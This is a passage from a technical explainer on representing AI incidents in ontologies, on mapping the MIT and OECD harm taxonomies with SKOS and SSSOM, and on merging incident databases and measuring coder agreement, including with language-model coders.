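The query returns `W:event` and `W:Amazon`. If the analyst leaves out `G:aiid`, it returns nothing, so the answer depends on the AIID's claim that this was an AI system. This dependence is hard to see in an ordinary table of incidents.

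The OECD's definition of an AI incident is closest to the causal class, because it requires that an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a reporting form with a compulsory question about how the system was related to the incident. The options include "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error", and people can choose more than one. The OECD's severity levels run from hazard to disaster, but none covers harm whose link to the AI system is uncertain.

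The OECD's definition also covers the development of AI systems, which the axiom does not. A company that breaks copyright law while collecting training data may cause harm before any system is in operation. Including such cases would require adding development to the axiom as another possible cause.

Neither the axiom nor the OECD's wording limits how indirect a cause can be. If AI software had predicted high demand for bear repellent and Amazon had stocked the can for that reason, the prediction would have indirectly led to the illness. The accident could then count as a causal AI incident even if a simple conveyor had pierced the can.

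The AIID counts a system as "implicated" unless the harm would probably have happened without it. This test doesn't exclude the sales forecast either, because without the forecast the can would not have been there. It can also exclude real causes. If the can had been about to fall and burst anyway, the machine would still have caused the illness but would fail the test. OWL can't express what would have happened otherwise, so a reasoner can't apply the test, and an editor has to apply it and record the result.

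Near misses need their own class. If an editor put one in this model's `AIIncident` class, the reasoner would infer that it included a harm.

Allmendinger and colleagues use "implicate" for companies that provided or deployed the system that caused the harm, as well as for systems. They assigned the provider and deployer roles from the news articles instead of the AIID's labels because the AIID had, for example, listed hackers who exploited one of Meta's AI systems as deployers alongside Meta. A database could keep both assignments in separate graphs.

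### What an AI system is, and when it becomes a different one

In this model, the AI system is the machine with its program installed. This suits a warehouse robot, because only a physical object can puncture a can. But people also use "AI system" to mean the program, a running copy of it, or a service such as a chatbot. In BFO, the program is information and the running copy is a process, so a project team has to choose one meaning or use several classes.

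*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), which avoids this choice. AIRO has one class for AI systems and a separate field, called modality, for whether a system exists as software, a service or something else. This is easier for editors, but it makes a reasoner less likely to catch a record that confuses a program with one of the machines running it.

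For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of the robot is the group of computers that runs it, but few people who complain about a chatbot mean the computers. It may be better to attach the facts to the conversation, which is a process that occurs at a definite time and involves both a user and some computers. An editor can then record which program was running and which company provided the program.

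Software updates raise a similar problem. Since a program is a pattern in BFO, an update most naturally creates a new program on the same machine. The model links the program to the operation (`W:operation executed _:program`) because the operation happened once, so no later update can make that statement false. In AIRO's sample data, the version number is attached to the system. If an editor overwrites it after an update, nobody can tell from the record which version was running when an accident happened.

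The OECD's form has an optional field for the system's name and version. If a faulty update caused an accident, a query could use this field to find other accidents with the same version, whoever owned the machines, as long as reporters had filled it in.

### Hazards as dispositions or events

The OECD's definition of an AI hazard covers circumstances as well as events. In AIRO, a hazard is a type of risk source, which is an element with the potential to give rise to risk. The word "potential" suggests a disposition in BFO. A can of bear repellent has a disposition to release an irritant when pierced, even if it sits safely on a shelf for years.

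Treating the hazard as a disposition would have helped investigators connect the Robbinsville accident with earlier ones. According to Wired's *Amazon Has a History of Bear Repellent Accidents* (2018), a robot ran over a can at an Amazon warehouse in Texas in 2015, and a worker in Indiana said a can had ruptured there earlier in 2018 after somebody dropped it. The Indiana worker suspected the packaging, which pops open when someone picks it up. Amazon confirmed both accidents but said their causes were different. In BFO, all three accidents realised the same kind of disposition. A query for that disposition would find all three, including the Indiana accident, which a query for robot accidents would miss.

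But some hazards are events. A robot that swings its arm and narrowly misses a worker is a process, and it would be odd to record only the robot's disposition to swing. An ontology can define a class that includes hazards of both kinds:

```
AIHazard EquivalentTo (HazardousDisposition or HazardousEvent)
```

This comes close to the OECD's definition, with dispositions representing some of its "circumstances", but it leaves out the condition that a hazard could "plausibly" lead to an incident. Every kitchen knife has a disposition to cut people, so somebody still has to decide which dispositions are worth recording.

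### Failures to act

One option on the OECD's form is "failure to act", for a system that didn't detect or respond to a problem "it was expected to handle". Perset and colleagues' example is a fraud detector that doesn't flag suspicious transactions, so someone loses money. The model's causal axiom requires an operation that induced the harm. An omission isn't a process, because nothing happens, so there may be no such operation.

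Often the system did carry out an operation. The fraud detector may have examined the transaction and given it a low score, which is an ordinary process with a bad result. Golpayegani and colleagues describe a more serious case, VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack again. Victims whose score is too low may not get police protection. The missing protection is an omission, but calculating the score is a process, so the model can record it. Whether that process "induced" a later attack is debatable, since the attacker is the more obvious cause.

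If the fraud detector was switched off, there is no operation to record. The model then needs a negative statement:

```
F:transfer   type        Fraud
F:transfer   coveredBy   F:detector
F:transfer   type        not (flaggedBy some FraudDetector)

MissedFraud EquivalentTo (Fraud and (coveredBy some FraudDetector)
                                and not (flaggedBy some FraudDetector))
```

The `coveredBy` line records that somebody expected this detector to check this transfer, perhaps because a contract required it. Without this condition, every fraud would count as missed by every detector that didn't flag it. Somebody also has to enter the third line because of the open-world assumption.

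The missed fraud still wouldn't be a causal AI incident under the earlier axiom. Worse, if an editor classed it as an AI incident, the reasoner would infer that some AI system had been operating, because the definition requires it. To include failures to act, a project would have to loosen that definition and add a separate class for harms that an AI system was supposed to prevent.

### Existing vocabularies of AI risk

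Several groups have published machine-readable vocabularies of AI risk. Golpayegani and colleagues built AIRO in OWL to help companies document their systems under the EU's AI Act. It has 56 classes and 61 relations. One half describes how someone uses an AI system, including its purpose, its deployer and the people it affects. The other half describes risks as a chain, in which a risk source gives rise to a risk, which has a consequence, which has an impact on people, society or the environment.

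The distinction between consequences and impacts responds to a complaint that international risk standards focus on an organisation's own objectives. In the Robbinsville accident, the closure of part of the warehouse for the day was arguably a consequence for Amazon, while the workers' illness was an impact.

A companion vocabulary, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), adds 402 classes that are more specific. It has 118 purposes and 44 risk sources but only five impacts, so it would need many more classes for harm before an incident database could rely on it. The focus on purposes fits VAIR's aim, because a system's purpose largely determines which rules apply to it under the AI Act.

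AIRO borrows terms from vocabularies for datasets, data quality, privacy and document metadata, but it doesn't build on an upper-level ontology. Its definition of risk, "the state of uncertainty associated with an AI system", would also be hard to place in BFO, because uncertainty depends partly on what people know. Golpayegani and colleagues reviewed ten ontologies on related subjects, such as explainability and bias, and found none that models AI risk as a whole. Their review wasn't meant to be exhaustive, so a BFO-based ontology of AI incidents may still exist.

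The developers checked AIRO and VAIR for contradictions with two reasoners and for common design mistakes with another program, which flagged relations with no limits on what they can connect and missing disjointness axioms. The developers had left out many of these restrictions on purpose to preserve flexibility. This makes the contradiction check less informative, because an ontology with few restrictions has few ways to contradict itself.

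The developers also used the vocabularies to describe a fictional exam-monitoring tool and two real cases from the AIAAIC Repository: VioGén and Uber's face-recognition check, which wrongly locked out drivers, many of them from ethnic minorities. These descriptions show that the vocabularies can represent such systems and their risks. But the developers wrote the descriptions themselves and acknowledge using only a few illustrative examples. They did not measure whether two people would describe the same case in the same way.

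Use by other researchers is better evidence. Golpayegani and colleagues found that 22 of the 63 works citing their first AIRO paper had reused the ontology. Of the 58 works citing VAIR, eight had reused the vocabulary and 14 had reused the accompanying analysis of which systems the AI Act treats as high-risk. Some researchers who cite VAIR seem more interested in the legal analysis than in the OWL classes.

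The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), which a W3C community group maintains, now includes parts of AIRO and VAIR. DPV began as a way to describe how organisations handle personal data. The group added extensions for AI and the AI Act and expanded those for technology and risk. Its members had to agree on each concept, which gave AIRO and VAIR some outside review but didn't test them on incident records. Golpayegani and colleagues don't mention an upper-level ontology in DPV, and they found only two studies that had reused AIRO through DPV.

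*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin et al., 2025) presents IBM's taxonomy for companies that use generative AI. The taxonomy sorts risks by where they originate, such as a model's training data or its output. Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source tools, links each risk to related risks in other taxonomies and to possible remedies. For example, it can link prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates a model through its instructions, to software that detects it.

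The developers wrote the Nexus ontology in LinkML, a modelling language that can produce OWL and RDF files, so people can use the ontology without writing OWL. An earlier IBM system, described in *Usage Governance Advisor* (2024), took its basic risk vocabulary from AIRO. Bagehorn and colleagues don't mention an upper-level ontology. They say many of IBM's business customers have used the Atlas, but report no test of whether it helps people find the right risks.

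*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), whose taxonomy for auditing AI systems is now part of Nexus, calls the Atlas one of the most operationally serious published frameworks. It also criticises the Atlas for sorting risks by stages in a system's life. Regulators sort them by kind of harm, so a company that uses the Atlas has to match the Atlas's categories to legal requirements itself.

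## Mapping one risk taxonomy onto another

Anyone who combines data from two incident databases has to match categories, as does a company that uses IBM's Atlas. The result is a mapping, a list of statements about how one taxonomy's categories relate to another's. Two categories may cover the same cases, one may be broader than the other, or they may partly overlap. A category may also have no counterpart.

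### The MIT AI Risk Repository

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 categories from 74 documents that classify AI risks, partly because the same name was being used for different risks. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model that leaks personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

Many of the 1,725 entries must describe nearly the same danger, because more than three quarters of the documents cover failures of AI systems. The repository began in August 2024 with about 770 entries from 43 documents, according to *Repository Update* (2025) by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains it. It passed 1,700 entries in December 2025. The initiative's website still gives an older total of more than 1,600 in places, so 1,725 appears to be the latest count.

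Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries in two ways. One is a causal taxonomy with three fields: whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after the system goes into use. Each field takes exactly one value, with "other" for mixed or unclear cases. The entries list AI systems as the cause of 42% of risks and humans as the cause of 38%.

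The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and a risk can belong to more than one domain:

| Domain | Subdomains (shortened) |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
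| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Centralisation of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

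A common list like this can save a lot of work. Mapping each of 74 taxonomies directly to every other would take 2,701 mappings (74 × 73 ÷ 2), whereas mapping each to the domain taxonomy takes only 74. Mapping through a common list loses some detail, because two categories can share a subdomain without having much in common. For example, the subdomain for fraud and manipulation includes student plagiarism, impersonation scams and humiliating sexual images. Many categories also have no counterpart in most other taxonomies, since the average document covers only eight of the 24 subdomains.

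Slattery and colleagues placed 87% of the entries in the domain taxonomy. The rest were too vague or didn't describe a risk. They haven't yet tested whether people outside their team would sort new risks the same way.

### A mapping between two lists of harms

The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to label the AIID's incidents in its AI Incident Tracker. Mylius, who developed the tracker, explained in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that the domain taxonomy sorts risks and so has no category for physical harm, financial loss or damage to property. Mylius therefore added ten categories of harm based on CSET's taxonomy.

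The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now has 13 categories. The three additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's grasp of what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Psychological harm was already a category in the first edition of CSET's taxonomy, which is still in the AI Incident Database.

The OECD's reporting form, which Perset and colleagues drew up, has seven named types of harm and an "other" option. The table below matches each MIT category to the closest OECD type. This is one possible mapping, based mainly on the names of the categories and on Perset and Aranda's notes to the OECD's definition of an incident.

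| MIT tracker category | Relation | OECD harm type |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Same as | Physical |
| Psychological harm | Same as | Psychological |
| Environmental damage | Same as | Environmental |
| Financial loss | Narrower than | Economic/property |
| Damage to property | Narrower than | Economic/property |
| Human/civil rights | Narrower than | Human or fundamental rights |
| Privacy infringement | Narrower than | Human or fundamental rights |
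| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | Narrower than | Human or fundamental rights |
| Harm to democratic norms | Narrower than | Public interest/critical infrastructure |
| Damage to infrastructure | Overlaps with | Public interest/critical infrastructure |
| Differential treatment | Overlaps with | Human or fundamental rights |
| Toxic or malicious content | Overlaps with | Human or fundamental rights |
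| Epistemic harm | Overlaps with | Human or fundamental rights |
| (none) | Unmatched | Reputational |

No MIT category is broader than its OECD counterpart, but each "narrower" row becomes a "broader" one when read from right to left.

Several rows are judgement calls. Perset and Aranda place hate speech and disinformation under fundamental rights, but a chatbot that only swears at people probably doesn't violate anyone's rights, so toxic content only overlaps with that type. The two infrastructure categories also overlap, because a cyberattack can disrupt a power grid without damaging it, and a robot can damage a minor footbridge that nobody considers critical. Harm to democratic norms counts as narrower only if "public interest" has a broad meaning.

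Even the OECD classifies reputational harm differently in its definition and its reporting form. In the definition, Perset and Aranda include it under rights when the victim is a person and under property when the victim is an organisation. The reporting form lists it as a separate type. The OECD would therefore need a mapping between the two.

### What gets lost on the way there and back

Suppose a chatbot leaks a patient's medical records and the tracker labels the incident a privacy infringement. Converting the record to the OECD's list changes the label to a violation of human or fundamental rights. If someone later converts the record back, the OECD label doesn't show whether the original label was privacy infringement, child abuse or another rights violation.

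Nine of the 13 MIT categories convert safely to an OECD type because each is the same as that type or narrower. Of these nine, only physical, psychological and environmental harm stay the same when converted back. The other four MIT categories only partly overlap with an OECD type, so someone has to read each record before converting it.

A record with an OECD type converts safely only if that type is one of the same three. If a chatbot falsely describes a lawyer as a criminal, the harm is reputational on the OECD's form. The tracker has no category for reputational harm, although it could record any lost income as a financial loss.

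Totals are even harder to convert than single records because one incident can cause several kinds of harm. If 40 incidents in the tracker involved financial loss and 20 involved property damage, then between 40 and 60 involved economic or property harm, and finding the exact number requires checking the individual records.

Severity is also hard to map. The tracker rates each of the 13 harms separately, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", and "negligible" includes no reported harm. The OECD's form has one severity field for the whole incident. An analyst converting tracker data has to choose the minimum rating that counts as a harm, then discard the separate ratings.

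Mylius suggests avoiding the problems of mapping by having a language model reread the original reports and apply whichever taxonomy the analyst wants. This can recover details that no mapping could. It wouldn't help with records whose owner shares only the labels, as a regulator with confidential reports might.

### Harm, cause and affected party

Mapping is hardest when two taxonomies classify risks by different criteria. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and someone falls ill. A list of harms would put this under physical harm, a list of causes under false information, and a list of affected parties under consumers. All three labels are correct, and none is a broader or narrower version of another.

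Many lists also mix these principles. Slattery and colleagues say their domain taxonomy classifies risks by effect, but "malicious actors and misuse" describes who is responsible and "lack of robustness" describes a technical failure. Mylius calls it a list of risks, which seems more accurate. The dangerous dose could reasonably go under false information, lack of robustness or overreliance, whose definition mentions medical emergencies.

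The tracker's list of harms is more consistent, but not completely. "Toxic or malicious content" is a cause of harm rather than a harm. Child sexual exploitation and abuse is defined partly by the victim's age, whereas CSET's taxonomy, as it appears in the AI Incident Database, has a separate field for whether an incident involved a minor.

Sorting only by cause would leave gaps. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy covers technical failures, and Paeth and colleagues admit that it fits poorly with malicious uses such as deepfakes. A deepfake that fools its victim has worked as its maker intended, so there may be no technical failure to classify.

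### Using facets instead of one tree

A single tree of categories has to divide incidents by one principle first. If it divides them by harm and then by cause, fraud cases are scattered among financial loss, psychological harm and several other branches. A tree that combined 13 harms, 24 risk subdomains and the eight affected groups on the OECD's form would also need 2,496 categories at its lowest level.

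The alternative is to give each principle its own field, or facet. An editor then chooses from three lists with 45 labels in total, and software can combine the chosen labels. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) uses three such facets for 499 incidents: the harm, the failure that led to it and the people who suffered it. The tracker works similarly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative offers a ready-made search on its timeline page for the risk subdomains behind incidents with severe or catastrophic harm.

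Facets make mapping easier because an analyst can match harms with harms and causes with causes. A category that mixes two principles can map to a combination of choices from two facets. For example, the tracker's category for child sexual exploitation and abuse corresponds fairly well to two choices on the OECD's form, "human or fundamental rights" as the harm and "children" as the affected group.

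This works properly only if the facets are independent, and the OECD's are not entirely independent. Critical infrastructure appears both as a type of harm and as a separate checkbox, so someone could tick one and forget the other. The same is true of human rights.

Separate lists can also lose the connections between their entries. Suppose a deepfake video call frightens a child and tricks the parents into paying a ransom. The record would list two harms, psychological and economic, and two affected groups, children and consumers, but not which group suffered which harm. RDF avoids this by giving each harm its own identifier and linking it to a victim.

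### Recording a mapping with SKOS and SSSOM

People often publish mappings as spreadsheets with one column for each taxonomy and nothing to show how the paired terms relate. *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* (Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a file that pairs "limb" in one anatomy ontology with "limb" in another without indicating that the two terms apply to different ranges of species.

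The Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS), a W3C standard for taxonomies and similar lists, has five relations for this purpose:

| SKOS relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `exactMatch` | People can confidently use the two categories interchangeably in a wide range of searches |
| `closeMatch` | The two are similar enough to be interchangeable in some searches |
| `broadMatch` | The second category is broader than the first |
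| `narrowMatch` | The second category is narrower than the first |
| `relatedMatch` | The two have some unspecified association |

SKOS has no relation for partial overlap. The four overlapping pairs in the harm mapping would have to use `relatedMatch`, which could also describe two categories with no cases in common.

SSSOM is a table format for mappings. In version 0.9, each row needs the two categories, the relation between them and how somebody established the match. Part of the harm mapping would look like this:

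```
subject_id           predicate_id        object_id               match_type
MIT:PhysicalHarm     skos:exactMatch     OECD:Physical           HumanCurated
MIT:FinancialLoss    skos:broadMatch     OECD:EconomicProperty   HumanCurated
MIT:PropertyDamage   skos:broadMatch     OECD:EconomicProperty   HumanCurated
MIT:ToxicContent     skos:relatedMatch   OECD:HumanRights        HumanCurated
```

Optional columns can hold the author, reviewer, date and level of confidence, so users can leave out doubtful matches that a program suggested. Recording the version of each taxonomy is also useful, because the tracker's list has grown from 10 categories to 13, and the repository, where Mylius counted 23 subdomains, now has 24.

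Matentzoglu and colleagues also want mapping files to record matches that people considered and rejected. Otherwise, if a file has no row for reputational harm, a reader can't tell whether that risk has no counterpart in the other taxonomy or nobody looked for one.

*Combining different points of view on plant descriptions* points out that one side of an SSSOM mapping can be an OWL class and the other a SKOS category. An incident ontology could therefore link to the OECD's list without anyone rewriting the list in OWL. But SSSOM's basic format pairs single terms, so it can't express a match between one category and a combination of two facets.

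These relations also don't cover differences in format. *Aligning Standards Communities for Omics Biodiversity Data* describes a mapping between two biodiversity standards in which even closely related terms can require values in different formats. The group that made the mapping proposed extra SSSOM columns for these differences. A mapping from the tracker's five severity levels to the OECD's tick boxes might need similar columns.

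Once the mapping is in RDF, SPARQL can use it without a reasoner. This query finds tracker incidents that involve economic or property harm:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?incident WHERE {
    ?incident   harmCategory      ?category .
    ?category   skos:broadMatch   OECD:EconomicProperty
}
```

`DISTINCT` ensures that an incident with both financial loss and damage to property appears only once.

### Why "same as" in OWL is usually too strong

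SKOS relations help people search, whereas OWL equivalence is a logical claim that a reasoner will act on. Suppose one analyst decides that financial loss is close enough to the OECD's economic type and enters the first of these lines, and a colleague correctly enters the second:

```
MIT:FinancialLoss    EquivalentTo   OECD:EconomicProperty
MIT:PropertyDamage   SubClassOf     OECD:EconomicProperty
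```

The reasoner infers that every case of property damage is a financial loss. If the tracker's categories also had an axiom that no harm is both, every recorded case of property damage would produce a contradiction. Using `skos:closeMatch` in the first line would avoid both problems.

Even the three "same as" rows in the harm mapping might not justify an equivalence. Declaring the two psychological categories equivalent means they cover exactly the same cases, including ones nobody has considered yet. But if a chatbot's threats cause a panic attack, one organisation might record psychological harm and the other physical harm. The two categories are still similar enough for most searches.

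OWL's `sameAs` is meant for individuals, not classes. SKOS treats each category as an individual, so people may use `sameAs` to map one category to another. This would merge everything recorded about the two categories. The OECD would be listed as a publisher of MIT's category, and the OECD's category would acquire MIT's five severity levels.

### How the number of categories changes a finding

Allmendinger and colleagues' November 2026 study shows how much the level of detail can matter. They checked whether companies had ever disclosed the type of risk behind each of 1,901 incidents, either before the incident or in their next filing. They mainly used the 24 MIT subdomains, but repeated the analysis with the seven domains and then with a single category for any AI harm. The table gives the share of incidents whose risk type remained undisclosed:

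| Categories used | All incidents | System failures | Social system harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 subdomains | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Seven domains | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

System failures here are cases in which an AI system breaks down, makes errors or comes under attack. Social system harms include mass disinformation, surveillance and the centralisation of power.

The percentages can only fall or stay the same from one row to the next, because a company that discloses a subdomain also discloses the domain that contains it. The size of the fall is more informative. For social system harms, the undisclosed share drops by 40 percentage points when the risks are grouped into seven domains, because each domain combines such a harm with risks that companies do mention. If a company warned investors that its chatbot might be inaccurate, the warning would also count,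 at the domain level, as disclosing damage to the information ecosystem.

Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that their finding holds under the coarser categories. Companies do leave out social system harms more often than system failures at every level, but the gap shrinks from 65 percentage points to 25 and then 13. Someone who saw only the last figure would probably find the result much less striking.

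The study makes a good case for using the 24 subdomains, which it calls the coarsest level that distinguishes these harms. With much narrower categories, many incidents would have counted as undisclosed even though the company had given some warning, because these warnings are often vague. Microsoft's January 2023 filing warned that "AI algorithms may be flawed", and the study counts this as disclosing the risk that Bing's chatbot would make things up. Almost half of the matches in a sample of 94 relied on general statements like this one.

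Even some of the 24 subdomains are too broad. Tesla's warnings about its cars counted as disclosing the poor performance of its factory robots, because both come under "lack of robustness".

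## Matching records and assigning categories in practice

A mapping between taxonomies is only as good as the labels people gave the records. Counting incidents across databases also requires working out which records describe the same incident. An OWL reasoner can't label the records or match them, because it starts from statements such as `A:17 sameAs B:402` and `A:harm17 type Injury`, which somebody has to supply. Language models now do much of this work for AI incidents.

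### Merging three databases

Allmendinger and colleagues had to match records on a large scale for their study of company filings. They combined the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and AIM, and ended up with 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. They treated one harmful event, or one continuous episode, as one incident, and counted later lawsuits, fines and recalls as part of it. The matching took six steps:

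1. They joined records that shared an AIID incident number or the web address of an article.
2. A language model screened each AIM event that the other two databases didn't cover. It kept the event only if harm had occurred and an AI system was part of how the harm came about.
3. Software formed clusters of records that had similar titles and summaries and dates within 45 days of each other.
4. A language model divided each cluster into groups, one for each incident.
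5. The model then compared pairs that the earlier steps might have wrongly kept apart. If it judged a pair to be the same incident, two more runs judged the pair without seeing the first answer, and the majority decided.
6. Each incident took the identifier of its AIID or AIAAIC record or, if it had neither, of its earliest record.

If two records cite the same article, that is strong evidence, but not proof, that they describe the same incident. Atherton and McGregor let AIID editors attach one report to both an incident record for a whole disinformation campaign and a separate record for one notable event within it. If a record in another database cites the same report, matching by web address could link that record to the wrong AIID record.

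The screening also preserved the difference in how the databases treat near misses. If only AIM has a record of an interrupted scam, the model should drop it because no harm occurred. But the researchers didn't screen AIID records this way, so the same event would stay in the collection if an AIID editor had recorded it as near harm.

The clustering saves a lot of work. Even 9,001 incidents make about 40.5 million possible pairs, which would be expensive to put to a language model one by one. The software instead scored the similarity of texts with a method called TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection as a whole. A score of 0 means that two texts have no words in common, and a score of 1 means that they use the same words in the same proportions. If every word had equal weight, "warehouse robot breaks worker wrist" and "robot injures warehouse worker" would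 share three words out of five and four, and the score would be:

3 ÷ √(5 × 4) ≈ 0.67

Records needed a score of only 0.2 to enter the same cluster, since a model would look at them again.

Two separate accidents can easily get a high score, as Amazon's three bear-repellent accidents probably would. The 45-day window keeps the 2015 accident in Texas out of the same cluster as the 2018 one in New Jersey. But if AIM records a lawsuit as a new event a year after a crash, the window also makes those two records unlikely to end up in one cluster. The later comparison of pairs might still match them. If it doesn't, the lawsuit counts as a second incident, contrary to the researchers' own definition.

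Editors at the AIID and AIAAIC had already decided which of their records were separate incidents, and the researchers were reluctant to overrule them. When the model divided up the clusters, it couldn't merge two records that the editors had kept separate. It could merge them only when comparing pairs, and only if their similarity score was at least 0.3 and a majority of the three verdicts favored merging.

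Of the 9,001 incidents, 2,872 come from the AIID and AIAAIC. The other 6,129 come only from AIM, so software compiled the original records for more than two-thirds of the merged collection. Allmendinger and colleagues tested the labels their model gave to incidents, but those tests don't measure how often it grouped the records correctly.

### Why doubtful matches stay apart

The researchers instructed the model to keep records separate when unsure, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". The total of 9,001 therefore probably includes some duplicates. These are likely most common among incidents that stayed in the news for a long time, so an injury count based on this collection could count injuries from the most publicised accidents more than once.

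In OWL, a wrong merge can do more damage than erasing one incident. Suppose that `A:17` and `B:402` were separate accidents at two fictional companies, Northgate and Holt, and somebody has linked them by mistake:

```
A:17    deployerIs   X:Northgate
B:402   deployerIs   X:Holt
A:17    sameAs       B:402
```

If the ontology also allows each incident at most one deployer, the reasoner infers that Northgate and Holt are the same company. It then applies everything recorded about either company to both. If Holt had two incidents on record and Northgate had 40, a search for Holt's incidents would return all 42. The reasoner would report a contradiction only if someone had stated that the two companies were different.

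A wrong `sameAs` link also affects records beyond the two it connects, because if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Suppose two accidents each have a correctly matched record in all three databases. A single mistaken `sameAs` between a record of one accident and a record of the other would merge all six records into one incident.

A missed match is much less harmful. Leaving out a `sameAs` statement doesn't make anything in the data false, and an editor can add it later. The researchers' cautious rule therefore suits OWL well, as long as no statement is added about pairs left unmatched. Recording every doubtful pair as `differentFrom` would state as fact something that is uncertain. The drawback is that totals will include some duplicates, which Allmendinger and colleagues in effect accepted.

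Human editors face a similar choice with the names of companies, people and systems. The AIID's software suggests pairs of names that may refer to the same thing, but Atherton and McGregor tell editors never to merge on the similarity score alone, because a company and its product, or a parent company and its subsidiary, could also score highly. Editors can't undo a merge through the ordinary interface, and reversing one may require restoring data from a backup. Merges also change how many incidents a company appears to have, so researchers should record the date of the data they used.

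### Identifiers and variants

Matching would be easier if databases cited one another's incident numbers. Allmendinger and colleagues could join records that shared an AIID number straight away, without comparing any text. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed an identifier that any database could use:

```
NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#
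```

The namespace is the organisation that issued the number. At first this would only be the AIID, but others were expected to follow, such as national databases with country codes. The last part, the variant number, distinguishes repeated incidents of the same kind, so `AIID:60.3` might be the third variant of the AIID's incident 60. An identifier without a variant number refers to the original incident, so all existing numbers stay valid.

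A variant is an incident with the same causes and AI system as one already in the database, and similar harms. McGregor and colleagues gave the example of face recognition that Israeli security forces used at checkpoints for Palestinians. If the system repeatedly misidentified people, editors would write up the first case in full and record each later one as a variant. McGregor and colleagues expected text and image generators to need the same treatment. Recording variants takes editors much less work, but anyone counting incident numbers would then count a thousand misidentifications as one incident.

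The AIID seems to have adopted only part of the proposal. In a December 2022 blog post, McGregor and colleagues called the identifier "planned" and announced that they were preparing the AIID's software to share data with other databases. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues still described variants as an AIID proposal. The October 2026 guide includes variants, but its instructions and templates refer to incidents by plain numbers. Under the guide, editors should usually just link two incidents as related if the system behind either is unknown.

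Allmendinger and colleagues' dataset has identifiers such as `A00845` and `X1109`. The letter apparently shows which database the number came from, so it acts as a private namespace.

The namespace is also the easiest part of the proposal to replace, because an IRI already shows who issued an identifier and every AIID incident has a permanent web address that could serve as an IRI. However, neither an IRI nor the 2022 identifier shows which records describe the same event. If the AIID and the OECD each numbered the same crash, it would have two unambiguous identifiers. The databases could avoid this by looking for an existing number before issuing a new one, but someone would still have to decide whether a new report described an event that already had a number.

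### Measuring agreement between coders

Incidents also need labels. Researchers call this work coding, and they usually test it by having two people code the same items independently. The share of items on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

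Suppose two editors each decide whether 100 incidents involved physical harm:

| | Second editor: yes | Second editor: no |
|---|---|---|
| First editor: yes | 15 | 5 |
| First editor: no | 5 | 75 |

They agree on 90 incidents. Each editor answers "yes" 20% of the time, so by chance both would answer "yes" for 4% of incidents (0.2 × 0.2) and "no" for 64% (0.8 × 0.8). The agreement expected by chance is therefore 68%, and kappa is:

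(0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

By a common convention, values between 0.61 and 0.80 are "substantial" agreement and higher ones are "almost perfect".

Now suppose the harm is much rarer. Both editors answer "yes" for one incident, each answers "yes" for five that the other rejects, and both answer "no" for the remaining 89. They still agree on 90 incidents, but kappa falls to 0.11, because two editors who nearly always answer "no" would agree on about 89 by chance. Many categories of AI harm are rare, so the percentage of agreement alone could make the coding look much better than it is.

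### Language models as coders

Allmendinger and colleagues used two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5.5 coded every incident, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently coded a 10% sample. On 100 incidents, Opus 5.5 and a human coder reached a kappa of 0.92 across the labels. Agreement between the two models, over three runs, depended on the label:

| Label | What it records | Kappa between the models |
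|---|---|---|
| Risk type | One of the 24 MIT subdomains | 0.88–0.90 |
| Provider | Who developed the system and put it on the market or into service | 0.86–0.92 |
| Harmed party | A person, a group, an organisation, society or nature | 0.76–0.83 |
| Impact layer | Whether the harm first arose in the system's output, in people's use of it or in wider society | 0.73–0.80 |
| Deployer | Who used the system under their own authority | 0.66–0.84 |

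The comparison with a human is more informative, since two models from the same company may well make the same mistakes. But it combines all the labels and involves only one person, so it doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 did worse on the harder labels or how well two people would have agreed. The wide range for deployers also means that running the same models again can change who appears responsible for an incident.

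Much of the consistency probably comes from the codebook, a long set of written rules. For example, the false-information category is only for content that misled someone, and the lack-of-robustness category is only for wrong actions, such as a robot's. A chatbot's advice to take a dangerous dose of medicine therefore goes under false information. The models also had to support each label with an exact quotation from the record or its articles, and a label was void if its quotation didn't appear there.

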